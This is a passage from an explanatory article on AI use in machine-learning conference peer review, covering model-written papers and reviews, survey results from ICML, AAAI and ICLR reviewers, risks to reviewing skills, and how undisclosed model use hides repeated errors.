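Peer review is only one of the checks on claims about AI. Researchers often read and criticise preprints before a conference accepts or rejects them, and other teams may try to reproduce an important result. AI companies announce many of their own findings without submitting them to a conference. A bad review at ICML does not decide what researchers believe, though acceptance affects which papers people read and who gets a job.

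Another fear is that models will both write and review papers. One ICML reviewer warned Kim and colleagues of a future in which models write papers "that pass LLM reviews". Gusev declares that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra have already written all the code and text of one paper, *Twice-Told Critiques*, following human ideas and outlines. If the reviewers of such a paper also delegate their work to models, perhaps no human will read it carefully at any stage. So far, there is little sign that conferences favour model-written papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* finds that model-aided papers at ICLR 2024 and 2025 tended to get lower scores than others.

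The long-term effect on reviewers is even less certain. People learn to judge research partly by reviewing it, and 37% of the respondents to ICML's survey were doctoral students. Some AAAI respondents worried that reliance on AI would erode reviewing skills, which would leave conferences with fewer people able to notice when a model's review is wrong. Finding out whether this happens would take years of following the same reviewers.

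Undisclosed use may also reduce trust in the field, although many researchers are open to model-written reviews if they are labelled. Of 1,457 ICML respondents, 53.9% supported some kind of trial of such reviews alongside human ones, and 29.9% opposed any use of fully automated reviews. Baumann and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews. These opinions concern open use, so they do not show how much undisclosed use has reduced trust.

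Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. If an accepted safety result later turns out to be wrong, the organisers will want to know why the reviewers missed the error. They can examine a review labelled as model-written and the model that wrote it, or ask a human reviewer what they checked. If a reviewer secretly used a model, the organisers may blame that person's lack of expertise and never discover that the same model missed the same kind of error in other papers.
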